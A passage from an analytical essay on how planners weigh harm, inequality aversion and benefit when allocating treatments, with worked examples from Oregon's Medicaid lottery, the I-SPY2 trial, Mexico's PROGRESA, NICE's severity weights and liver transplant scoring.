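| Die either way | 51% | 30% |
| Total who survive with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Total who survive without it | 21% | 21% |

Each column has four unknown shares, but the trial supplies only three facts about them: the two survival rates and the total of 100%. The harmed share could therefore be anything from 0 to 21%, and a larger trial would not narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the share of people a treatment makes worse off, and points out that even a drug with no average effect could harm many people.

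Mueller and Pearl distinguish the women from the men by adding records of patients who chose for themselves. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain that combining such records with the trial shows how people who would choose the drug fare with and without it. But a doctor can ask patients what they would choose and treat the answer as another patient characteristic. In their 2024 *Rejoinder*, Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that people who reason about individual harm and people who reject the idea will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

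### Counting a loss more heavily than a gain

The disagreement is about cases where losses count for more than gains. Let h be the harmed share. The saved share is then 0.28 + h, and if one death that the drug causes counts as much as k deaths that it prevents, the value of giving the drug is

(0.28 + h) − k·h = 0.28 − (k − 1)·h.

At k = 1, h drops out, so the trial results are enough to settle the question. At k = 3, the value is 0.28 for the women and −0.14 for the men, so a planner who knew the table would treat only the women. A planner who had only the trial results would know that the value for each sex lies between −0.14 and 0.28.

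A planner can use minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. Treating everybody risks losing 0.14 and treating nobody risks losing 0.28. Treating a random two thirds limits the loss to 0.093 in either case. In general, if the value of treating everybody lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the planner treats a random share U/(U − L).

This caution leads to about nine more deaths per 100, because only two thirds of patients get the drug instead of all of them. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud argue that "first, do no harm" need not refer to individual outcomes. In medical ethics, doctors are usually judged by whether they took due care, and a doctor who gives the treatment with the better expected result for similar patients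 has done so, even if it kills the patient.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the asymmetry against an example in which a rule of this kind prefers Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. They compare this to a judge deciding whether to release a defendant or demand cash bail, where the chance of rearrest is one in six after release and one in seven with bail. If a defendant's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge might reasonably give twice as much weight to harm the state causes as to harm it prevents, and so release the defendant. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are coherent if people rank pairs of outcomes (what happened and what would have happened) instead of outcomes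 alone.

The reply works in the judge's case because release is a natural default. The case of the two revolvers has no such default, so there is no basis for calling one death caused and the other merely not prevented. Anyone who gives losses extra weight has to say what counts as the default.

A coherent objective may still not be measurable. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that data from a randomised trial can rank policies under such an objective only if it is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. With two options, every additive objective ranks policies the same way as some ordinary objective that depends only on the outcome that occurs, but this is not true with three or more options. For example, a judge who can release, supervise or detain may want a penalty for detaining people who would have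 committed no crime if released. Data can identify that penalty because it involves only one potential outcome. Data cannot identify a penalty for releasing people who then commit a crime but would not have done so under supervision, because it involves two potential outcomes.

### Oregon's waiting list

In 2008, Oregon filled places in a Medicaid programme by drawing names at random from a waiting list. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (Ben-Michael, 2025) uses records of 13,009 people on the list, 48% of whom the state selected. The outcome is a person's number of emergency department visits for problems that a family doctor could have treated, capped at 10. Their utility is 10 minus that number.

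The study compares the lottery with an ideal rule that offers Medicaid only to people who would make fewer visits with the offer than without it. Nobody could use this rule, because it requires knowing how many visits each person would make in both cases, but it serves as a benchmark.

The calculation extends the table for the drug. For each person's characteristics, a model estimates the chances of 0, 1, 2 and up to 10 visits with the offer, and the same without it. The chance of each combination of visits with and without the offer is unknown, and these chances form a table with 11 rows and 11 columns. The estimates impose 21 constraints on its 121 cells. A linear program, which finds the highest value of a sum under such constraints, finds the table that makes the lottery look worst. Ben-Michael repeats this for all 13,009 people, averages the results and corrects for errors in the estimated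 chances. Solving the programs takes less than two seconds.

The lottery led to at most 0.37 more visits per person than the ideal rule would have, and at most 21.9% of people made more visits than they would have under that rule. People made only 0.4 visits on average, so the data do not rule out that the ideal rule would have prevented nearly all of them. Most people made no visits, and a trial cannot show whether those who did would also have made visits in the other group. For people with no emergency visits before the lottery, the upper bound is much smaller.

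### What the concave function applies to

For decisions about whom to select, Ben-Michael uses the power family, with a parameter λ that equals 1 − ε in the notation used earlier. If a rule gives people with characteristics X a chance π(X) of selection, welfare is the average of

(v^λ − 1)/λ, where v = u(Y(0)) + π(X) · [u(Y(1)) − u(Y(0))]

and u is utility. At λ = 1 this is the plain average, and inequality aversion rises as λ falls.

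The concave function applies to v, one person's expected utility over the lottery draw. An ex post prioritarian would instead apply it to the utility the person ends up with, and the Kenyan study applies it to the average for people with the same records. To compute v, the planner has to know both of that person's potential outcomes.

For example, suppose that half the people have a utility of 9 and half have 1 without an offer, while half have 8 and half have 1 with an offer. In one population, the offer lowers the people at 9 to 8 and leaves the others at 1. In another, it lowers the people at 9 to 1 and raises the others from 1 to 8. The table gives average welfare using square roots.

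| Chance of selection | Function of final utility, either population | Function of v, few affected | Function of v, everybody affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One half | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

A trial can fill in every row except the middle one. When the chance is 0 or 1, v is one of the two outcomes, so welfare depends only on distributions that the trial reveals. Welfare is unidentifiable here only when the planner combines inequality aversion with a lottery and judges people by their chances. If the offer changes everybody's utility, the lottery gives each person an expected utility of about 5, and the best chance of selection is 45%. A planner who applies the function to final utility would select nobody in either population.

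### A lottery's regret and the scale of λ

Ben-Michael finds that the upper bound on the lottery's regret, its shortfall from the ideal rule, is largest near λ = 1 and shrinks as λ falls to −1. Planners who dislike inequality therefore seem to have less reason to object to a lottery.

Much of the decline could come from the units, though. Suppose a lottery chooses with equal probability between giving everybody one visit and giving everybody none. Each person's expected utility is 9.5, instead of 10 with a guaranteed visit. The regret is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.051 at λ = 0 and 0.0053 at λ = −1, although people lose the same amount in each case. If regret is converted into representative utility, as with representative income, the loss is 0.5 in all three cases. Comparing planners with different values of λ requires such a conversion, but the reported bounds are in the formula's own units.

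The recommended rules are easier to compare, because a chance of selection means the same thing at every λ. Ben-Michael looks for the minimax-regret rule among those in which the chance changes smoothly with a person's number of earlier emergency visits. At λ = 1 the rule selects nobody, because the offer of Medicaid leads to more visits on average, and so lowers average utility, at every number of earlier visits. As λ falls, the chance of selection rises with the number of earlier visits. At still lower values, the chances become more equal.

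When welfare is a plain average, it is linear in the chance of selection, so the best chance for any one kind of person is 0 or 1. Applying a concave function to v makes the relationship curved, so an intermediate chance can be best. This favours hedging when the planner does not know whom the offer would help.

Ben-Michael notes that reducing these visits is not Medicaid's only goal. An extra visit may also mean that someone who used to go without care now gets it, and a utility of 10 minus visits counts that as a loss. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a utilitarian should close the programme.

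### Requiring that most people gain

Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, base the decision directly on the distribution of individual gains. Their planner picks a fraction τ, finds the gain at that rank among people with the same characteristics, and treats the group if that gain is not negative. At τ = 0.25, the planner treats a group only if at least three quarters of its members would not lose. Cui and Han call a planner with a low τ prudent and one with a high τ negligent. At τ = 0.5, the rule follows a majority vote in which people vote for the treatment if they would gain from it.

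If 60% of a group would lose 1 and 40% would gain 5, the average gain is 1.4, so a utilitarian would treat the group, though a majority would vote against treatment. But the rule ignores the size of losses. If 80% would gain 1 and 20% would lose 100, a planner with τ = 0.25 would treat the group even though its members would lose 19.2 on average. The planner would need a τ below 0.2 to avoid this.

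A trial gives only a range, from L to U, for the gain at a given rank. Cui and Han apply minimax regret to this range. If the planner may use a lottery, the same formula, U/(U − L), gives the probability of treatment. Otherwise, the planner treats when U is larger than the absolute value of L. They can narrow the range by assuming that people who would do better than others without the treatment also tend to do better with it. This assumption is plausible in many settings, but no data can confirm it.

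Cui and Han apply the method with τ = 0.25 to the JTPA job training data and report the results for six workers. Adding the assumption reverses the recommendation for four of them, twice in favour of training and twice against it. For two of the six, the range with the assumption lies entirely outside the range without it. For one of these two, the range is 3.7 to 15.1 without the assumption and −3.2 to −1.2 with it. An assumption can only rule out possibilities, so it cannot move correct bounds outside the original range. At least some of the estimates must therefore be wrong, and the planner should not use them to turn down an individual applicant.

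### A limit on expected harm

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, keep the utilitarian objective but limit expected harm. Their planner starts from the treatments people get now and looks for the change that raises the average outcome most while keeping that harm below a budget B. Harm is the amount by which a person ends up worse off than under the current policy, and the planner assumes the worst case consistent with the data. Unlike Cui and Han's rule, the limit accounts for the size of each loss.

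The planner ranks groups, defined by their characteristics and current treatment, by a priority score:

score = average gain from switching to the group's best treatment ÷ worst-case expected harm from switching.

The planner switches groups in descending order of the score until the harm budget runs out. Each group that switches moves straight to its best treatment, skipping any that are only somewhat better than its current one. Scauda and colleagues call this "leapfrogging" and prove that it is optimal if, for every group, the best treatment improves the whole distribution of outcomes.

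For success-or-failure outcomes, the worst-case harm is the lower of the current success rate and the failure rate under the best treatment. In one of their examples, switching would raise the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The gains are 50 and 40 points, so a utilitarian planner with few places starts with the first group. The worst-case harms are 15% and 5%. Dividing each gain by its worst-case harm gives scores of 3.3 and 8, so the harm-averse planner starts with the second group.

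Suppose each group has 50 people and the budget allows at most five of the 100 to suffer harm. Switching the whole second group uses half the budget and adds 20 successes. The other half is enough to switch a third of the first group, which adds about eight more. Starting with the first group would use the whole budget on two thirds of its members and add only 17 successes.

If we assume that people's two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated, the worst-case harm in the first group falls from 15% to 5.25%. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) criticises a related method for relying on this assumption, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) addresses the separate problem of sampling error. It gives a limit on the share of people harmed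 that holds for any sample size if the treatment probabilities are known.

### Breast cancer treatments in I-SPY2

Scauda and colleagues apply the score to I-SPY2, an ongoing trial that compares many breast cancer drugs given before surgery. They use 987 patients in ten treatment arms, including a control arm, and divide the patients into four subtypes by the receptors on their tumours. Success means the tumour responds completely to treatment. Combinations of subtype and treatment with high scores are the first that doctors should stop using.

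The control treatment for triple-negative tumours, which lack all three of the usual receptors, ranks first both by average gain and by the score that assumes no negative correlation. Among patients with these tumours, 19% responded to the control treatment and 66% to the best drug. The score that assumes nothing puts three control groups in the top tier, although the article names one of them twice. One of the three has the highest response rate of the four control groups, 42%. It scores well because 80% of patients with that subtype responded to the best drug, so few could lose by switching.

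The sample is small for ranking the combinations. In simulations with the trial's actual group sizes, the estimated top three or top six included only about half of the true ones. To sort the combinations into tiers, the researchers required only a 70% probability that one outranked another. They warn that the raw response rates may be misleading because patients' chances of assignment in the trial depended on finer details than the four subtypes. They also say that the analysis is not clinical advice.

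### Losers and the worst-off

Scauda and colleagues note a "formal affinity" between their ranking and Rawls's lexical priority, since a group with a lower score gets nothing until the planner has dealt with the groups above it. But they point out that their objective is still the average outcome, so they get the strict ordering without maximin. They add that their limit on harm protects people whom a change would make worse off, who need not be badly off in absolute terms. The limit also applies to the population as a whole, so it does not guarantee that any individual or group avoids harm.

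The ordering can disadvantage the worst-off. In the example above, the group with a 15% success rate waits behind the group with a 55% rate. The ordering can also favour the worst-off if they have almost nothing to lose. A group whose success rate would rise from 2% to 22% has a worst-case harm of 2% and a score of 10, which puts it ahead of both groups.

A limit on harm also protects existing advantages. Suppose a reform would move one person from 10 to 40 and another from 100 to 80. The sum, the minimum, and every prioritarian and rank-weighted total would rise, but the average harm would be 10 per person, so a limit below 10 would block the reform. A concave function of final outcomes protects people whose losses leave them badly off, but it gives no special protection to someone who falls from 100 to 80, and a prioritarian would see no reason to give any.

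In their closing section, Cui and Han distinguish between attending to the people whom the treatment affects worst and attending to those who would be worst off without it. A planner could pursue the second aim by, for example, maximising the average gain among people whose untreated outcome would fall below some threshold. This is close to what many prioritarians want, but a trial does not identify that gain either. The control group shows how many people would be below the threshold without treatment, but not which members of the treated group would have been. A trial can estimate the average outcome of the poorest fraction under a rule, which Fan and colleagues maximise, but the people in that fraction may not be those who would be worst off without treatment.

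## PROGRESA in Mexico: the welfare weights a policy implies

In the cases so far, researchers start with a welfare objective and work out whom to treat. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) instead start with a programme's existing ranking of applicants and look for the welfare weights that would justify it. Their example is PROGRESA, a cash transfer programme that the Mexican government launched in 1997.

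Researchers need to know how much each household would gain from a programme, as well as how it ranks them, before they can say whether it favours a group. Suppose a programme puts poor households ahead of rich ones. If each would gain 5 from a transfer, the planner must be giving the poor more weight. If a poor household would gain 10 and a rich one 5, equal weights would produce the same ranking, and the planner could even give the rich household almost twice the poor one's weight and still put the poor one first.

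### The programme and its trial

PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 US dollars at the time. Households had to keep up school attendance or regular visits to a doctor, and about 99% of them did. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. To build the score, they classified households as poor or not poor by income per head, then created a formula that approximated this classification from characteristics such as household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Villagers reviewed the resulting lists at meetings and changed a few entries. Like the proxy means tests discussed earlier, the score predicted poverty and did not estimate how much a household would gain from the program.

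The government chose 320 of 506 villages at random to start the programme in summer 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000, which created a trial. Björkegren and colleagues study 7,767 households that had both a child aged five or under and a child aged 6 to 16. They measure consumption per head, sick days among the younger children and missed school days among the older ones. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child, but it hardly changed school attendance.

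### From a ranking to a set of weights

The researchers write the value of paying household i as

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) · ( β₁·Δv₁ᵢ + β₂·Δv₂ᵢ + β₃·Δv₃ᵢ + α ).

The three Δv terms are the household's predicted gains in (log) consumption, health and schooling, and each β is the weight on that outcome. The constant α is the value of paying a household regardless of what the money achieves. The researchers set α to 1 and measure the βs relative to it. The welfare weight w depends on the household's income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and schooling of its head.

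The first step is to use the trial data to predict each household's gains, with a linear regression in which the programme's effect varies with household characteristics. Causal forests, which the Kenyan study used, give similar results. The second step is to find the values of w and β that make the actual ranking most probable. The statistical model treats the ranking as a series of picks, the first from the whole list and each later one from the households that remain. Households with a larger ΔS are more likely to be picked next, but the model includes some randomness to allow for mistakes and measurement error.

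This works only if some characteristics affect the gains without affecting the welfare weights, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. Otherwise the researchers could set every β to zero and explain any ranking by the weights alone. Björkegren and colleagues assume that detailed household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affects gains but not weights. Two households can then have the same welfare weight and different predicted gains. If the score tends to put the one with larger gains first, the ranking implies a positive value for gains. The researchers can then find the welfare weights by comparing households with similar gains and different incomes, sizes or ethnicity.

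Someone who rejects the restriction can still assume some of the weights and estimate the rest. For example, they could give every household equal weight and find the outcome weights that best fit the ranking.

### What the PROGRESA ranking implies

The table shows the estimates as multipliers, so 0.5 means that the characteristic halves a household's priority or weight. The last column comes from a survey of Mexican residents that Björkegren and colleagues ran in 2023.

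| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

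Indigenous households ranked well above other households with the same income, size, and age and schooling of the head. But they also gained much more, especially in consumption. Once the researchers account for these gains, the ranking implies a weight about 16% lower for indigenous households (interval 4% to 20% lower). Poorer, larger and less educated households still have extra weight after this adjustment. The extra weight on low income is in addition to the effect of measuring consumption in logarithms, which already halves the value of an extra peso when a household's consumption doubles.

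In 2003 the government expanded the programme and changed the score to favour older and smaller households. The new score implies a slightly higher weight for indigenous households than for others, and less extra weight for the poor.

The outcome weights are harder to interpret, because families choose how to spend the money. If officials fully trusted those choices, they would value the extra spending power, which is part of α, and would give no extra priority to households whose measured consumption rose more. But β for consumption is clearly positive. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the policy was paternalistic, meaning that it valued consumption more than families did. They suggest in VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) that officials may have worried that parents spent too little on their children. About 55% of the programme's estimated value comes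 from the payment itself, 45% from consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling.

### Other rankings the same data could support

The researchers also start from chosen weights and derive the ranking. The table gives the expected averages if each ranking were used to pay as many households as PROGRESA did. The last three rows keep the implied welfare weights but each count only one outcome.

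| Ranking | Indigenous households | Who comes first by income | Consumption compared with actual score | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual score | ahead | poorer | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' weights | further ahead | poorer | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | further ahead | poorer | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Consumption only | further ahead | poorer | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
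| Schooling only | slightly behind | richer | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Health only | about level | richer | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

A planner who cared only about school attendance would put richer households first. Björkegren and colleagues write that the health-only ranking largely keeps the priority for indigenous households, but they estimate that priority to be close to zero.

The averages differ little because the programme covered about 86% of the households in the sample. Any two ways of choosing 86 households out of 100 have at least 72 households in common. The choice of weights would matter more in a programme that could pay only one household in ten.

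### How mistakes can look like values

The finding about indigenous households depends on the shape of the utility curve. Suppose the programme would raise a poor indigenous household's consumption from 100 pesos to 115 and a better-off household's from 200 to 220, and it ranks the indigenous household higher. In logarithms, the gains are 0.140 and 0.095, so the ranking is consistent with a lower weight on the indigenous household. In pesos, the gains are 15 and 20, so the indigenous household must have at least a third more weight. When the researchers measure consumption in pesos, the estimated weight on indigenous households becomes higher than on others. It also becomes higher when they use only the eligibility decision and ignore the rest of the ranking.

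Larger gains probably explain much of the priority for indigenous households. It is unclear whether their remaining welfare weight is slightly above or slightly below that of other households.

A policy can also imply welfare weights that nobody chose. Suppose an agency ranks two equally poor groups equally, but one would gain twice as much from a transfer. That group's implied weight would be half the other's, even if the officials never thought about gains. PROGRESA's officials built their score to identify poor households, before the trial could show who benefited, and this may be the only reason for the low implied weight on indigenous households. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have had different beliefs about the programme's effects, and suggest that officials who see the results can correct the policy.

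Omitted variables cause similar problems. If officials discriminated by race and the model omitted race, the discrimination could show up as a preference about income. The exclusion restriction carries the same risk. The poverty score took household composition into account, so some households may have ranked higher because their composition was treated as a sign of need. The method would then attribute their higher rank to their gains, which could partly explain why the policy looks paternalistic.

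### Asking residents

The 2023 survey avoids some of these problems by asking 429 Mexican residents directly. Respondents made a series of choices between households as the terms changed step by step, and the point at which they switched showed how much weight they gave each kind of household. The researchers used the median answer. Respondents also said how far the government should trust parents to decide what is best for their children, and their answers supported some paternalism. Respondents put more weight on children's health and schooling than the 1999 score implies.

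Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' welfare weights as similar to those implied by the policy, but the similarity is limited. The residents' median weights favour indigenous households and slightly favour older heads, the opposite of the 1999 score. Both sets of weights favour poor and large households, but the survey's intervals for income and household size include no preference. The absolute sizes of the weights are also hard to compare, because those of the implied weights depend on how much randomness the model allows in the ranking, so relative sizes are more informative. Residents gave indigenous households about the same advantage as households whose head had not finished middle school, whereas the 1999 score implies a large advantage for low schooling and none for indigenous status.

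### Weights that officials write down

Officials can also set weights openly. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in perfect health. A treatment usually has to cost less than £25,000 to £35,000 for each QALY it adds. Since 2022, NICE has given more weight to QALYs that go to patients with severe conditions, as the table shows.

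| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of expected future health lost | QALYs lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | less than 85% | less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | at least 95% | at least 18 |

NICE compares the patients' expected future health under current care with that of people of the same age and sex in the general population. If the two measures of loss give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

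*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of 20-year-olds whose condition halves their quality of life and shortens their lives from 80 years to 70. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35 QALYs, or 58%. NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss to about 13.5 QALYs and gives a weight of 1.2. Without discounting, the loss would appear to earn the top weight.

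A weight of 1.7 can lead NICE to accept a treatment that reduces total health. Suppose a treatment costs £40,000 and adds one QALY, and the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for £25,000. If the NHS pays for the treatment, other patients lose 1.6 QALYs. With the weight, the treatment's gain counts as 1.7 QALYs, so the committee can recommend it. Under NICE's manual, such losses are acceptable on ethical grounds.

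The weights depend only on future health, so they express what Parfit would call temporal priority. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old who would both die within weeks get the same weight of 1.7, although one has already lived fifty years longer. The measure in QALYs partly favours younger patients. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, calculate that people from about age 62 have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so they normally qualify only through the percentage measure.

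### How NICE chose 1.2 and 1.7

The severity weights replaced an earlier rule that gave a weight of around 1.7 to treatments that extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. According to *NICE's new methods*, NICE adopted that rule after criticism for rejecting several life-extending cancer drugs in the late 2000s. When NICE (2022) proposed dropping the rule, it said there was no evidence that society valued treatments at the end of life more, but there was evidence that society valued gains in very severe disease.

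Wailoo and colleagues explain that NICE chose the weights and cut-offs to keep the average weight across past decisions about the same, rather than basing them on that evidence. The aim was to leave the effect on other patients unchanged. The calculation used 364 decisions and treated each as equally expensive. Across the 464 earlier decisions in their larger sample, the average severity weight would have been 1.116. In the 91 decisions after the change, it was 1.125, a difference well within the range of chance. Most treatments that met the old end-of-life criteria would still get extra weight, but usually 1.2 instead of 1.7.

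The total amount of priority therefore comes from a rule that NICE itself thought lacked support. In this sense, NICE's severity weights are also inferred from past decisions. NICE monitors the average weight and plans to investigate if it falls below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

Another problem is that the weights apply only to the patients who gain. NICE acknowledges that it lacks complete information about what the NHS gives up to pay for new treatments, and the patients who lose care may also be severely ill. In the £40,000 example, if their conditions also had a weight of 1.7, their loss would count as 2.7 QALYs, more than the gain of 1.7. A prioritarian would give severely ill patients the same weight whether they gain or lose care.

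### Whether the public agrees

NICE says it introduced the severity weights partly because they match society's values. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim in a survey of 990 people. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry paid for the study, and drug companies could charge more if the weights rose.

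Hayes and colleagues used the person trade-off method, in which respondents say how many patients of one kind they would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number of another kind. If treating 100 severely ill patients does as much good as treating 170 mildly ill ones, each severely ill patient has a weight of 1.7. The mildly ill group in the survey had lost 20% of their future health. The median weight rose to about 1.7 for patients who had lost 65%, then levelled off. Respondents considered a condition "severe" from a loss of about 50% and "very severe" from about 65%, whereas NICE's cut-offs are 85% and 95%.

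Hayes and colleagues conclude that the public gives more weight than NICE to gains at almost every level of severity. But a health service with a fixed budget has to compare patients, so relative weights matter. NICE gives patients who have lost 96% of their future health 1.7 times the weight of patients who have lost 70%. The median respondent gives the two groups about the same weight, which shows less concern than NICE for the very worst-off relative to moderately severe cases.

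Treating the share of future health that patients keep as their well-being puts the weights on the scale of inequality aversion used earlier. Relative to the mildly ill group, who keep 80%, a weight of 1.7 for patients who keep 35% corresponds to an ε of about 0.6. NICE gives the same weight only to patients who keep 5% or less, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.2. Both are much lower than the range of 1.2 to 1.8 that some of the philosophers' cases suggested. The comparison is rough, because no power function levels off as the respondents' weights do.

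Officials elsewhere have made other choices. Hayes and colleagues report that the acceptable cost per QALY in Norway triples between the mildest and most severe conditions, with severity measured by the number of QALYs lost. In the Netherlands, where severity is measured by the percentage of QALYs lost, it quadruples from €20,000 to €80,000, and the top band starts at a loss of about 70%.

### Whether revealed weights have moral authority

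The case for following public opinion is partly democratic. Hayes and colleagues argue that health agencies should reflect the values of the society they act for. *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* reports a related argument, that the public should decide how much different states of health are worth because public money pays for care.

But surveys do not give agencies a stable answer to follow. Hayes and colleagues cite a review in which the average respondent valued a gain for a severely ill person as much as a gain two or three times larger for a less ill person. Estimates of this ratio ranged from below 1 to more than 100 across the studies. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?* describes another review, of 19 studies, which found that most people favoured the severely ill but that the size of the preference depended heavily on the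 experiment's design. In a British choice experiment, *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, people favoured conditions with no other treatment but showed no overall preference for conditions that shorten life.

Even if residents' answers were stable, they would not be enough to justify a weight. If Mexican residents had said that indigenous households should count half as much as others, the government would have had no good reason to comply. So the fact that residents favored extra weight for indigenous households does not by itself justify that weight. Public support matters more for whether an agency may adopt a weight than for whether the weight is right.

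Weights inferred from a programme have even less authority, because researchers choose them to fit the programme. Citing them to defend the programme is therefore circular, and some set of weights fits even an unjust ranking.

Philosophers also infer weights from judgments about cases, as in the earlier table of inequality aversion, which used Nagel's and Parfit's cases. But Nagel and Parfit knew how badly off everyone was and how much each person stood to gain when they made their judgments. A decision is evidence of its makers' values to the extent that they had the same information. NICE's committees see estimates of the costs and gains of the treatments they assess, so their decisions are better evidence of values than a poverty score designed without any estimate of gains.

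Implied weights are more useful for checking a policy. An official who learns that a score gives indigenous households less weight than others can defend this or change the score. Björkegren and colleagues suggest in VoxDev that campaigners could also use implied weights, for example by working out the weights implied by a proposed vaccine allocation and presenting them at a public hearing.

NICE is collecting more evidence through a larger survey of public preferences. The main phase began in January 2026, and the final report is due by the end of 2027 (NICE, *Questions from the public*, 2026). The results could inform the severity weights, but NICE would still have to decide how much weight to give severely ill patients who lose care when it approves a new treatment.

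## Liver transplants: the sickest first or the greatest benefit

NICE decides which treatments to fund for whole groups of patients, but a transplant service has to pick one person each time a liver becomes available. The United States ranks patients mainly by their risk of dying soon without a transplant. This is risk-based targeting, which uses only the untreated outcome Y(0). Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has ranked most adults on its list by how many extra days of life a transplant would give them. This ranks patients by the gain, Y(1) − Y(0), as a utilitarian planner would.

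### The two scores

The American score is the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. The original version combines three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 · ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 · ln(INR) + 9.57 · ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. The score runs from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a higher risk of death within three months. MELD-Na adds the level of sodium in the blood. Saudi Arabia also uses this version, according to SCOT's *Liver Allocation Policy* (2025). The current American version, MELD 3.0, also adds the patient's sex and the level of albumin, a protein that the liver makes. None of these versions uses age.

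The British score is the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS):

TBS = predicted days alive with this liver − predicted days alive without a transplant,

with both predictions covering the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor that go into the calculation, including the patient's age, the type of liver disease and the donor's age. Because the donor matters, a patient's score changes with each liver.

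Suppose Anna and Ben are both waiting. Their blood results give the MELD scores in the table, and the survival predictions are invented.

| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilirubin, INR, creatinine | 12, 2.5, 2.5 | 6, 1.8, 1.0 |
| MELD | 35 | 20 |
| Days alive without a transplant | 60 | 400 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Gain | 940 | 1,200 |

The American ranking puts Anna first and the British ranking puts Ben first. If there is only ever one liver, giving it to Anna leaves her with 1,000 days and Ben with 400, while giving it to Ben leaves Anna with 60 and him with 1,600. Maximin chooses Anna and the plain sum chooses Ben. A prioritarian with a power function chooses Anna if ε is above about 0.3, so even mild inequality aversion leads to the same choice as MELD here.

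The size of the benefit matters more when a transplant would barely help the sickest patient. If Anna would live only 70 days with the liver, MELD and maximin would still put her first, but a prioritarian with moderate inequality aversion would switch to Ben. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients*, a 2020 review, warns that ranking by MELD risks futile transplants unless doctors set a limit beyond which a patient is too ill to benefit.

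The British comparison has a different weakness, because it assumes that a patient who doesn't get this liver will never get one. Ben may well live long enough to be offered another liver, but Anna will not. If a spare liver arrived after 100 days, treating Anna first would save both. In a permanent shortage, somebody else on the list also needs the next liver, but a patient who can safely wait still loses less by waiting than the score implies.

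Das describes three principles that institutions use: greatest need, best final outcome and greatest improvement. MELD follows the need principle and the TBS the improvement principle. Das suggests that transplant systems tend to favour the sickest, even where treating people earlier would give better results overall, because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025) notes that survival after a transplant is also hard to predict, which has kept most countries using MELD or a modified form of it.

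### What MELD leaves out

Some patients need a liver although their blood tests look fairly good. A liver tumour, for example, can grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile, while bilirubin and INR hardly change. The United States gives such patients an assigned "exception score" in place of the calculated one. OPTN (2017), the American transplant network, proposed setting these scores just below the median MELD at which patients in the same area were getting transplants. One aim was to slow "MELD inflation", the steady rise in the score a patient needed for a transplant. UNOS, the non-profit organisation that has long run the network, explains that the benchmark now depends on the hospital where the donor is.

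These adjustments have not made the groups equal. According to *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023), Americans with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, still wait less, get transplants more often and die less often on the list than other patients. The study proposes a single benefit score for everyone, but acknowledges that some people are uncomfortable basing a decision on what will happen after the operation.

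An exception score is in effect a welfare weight that a committee chooses for a diagnosis. MELD therefore still requires value judgements about who is worse off, but most of them are in a list of exceptions, where people can at least see them.

### What happened after the UK changed

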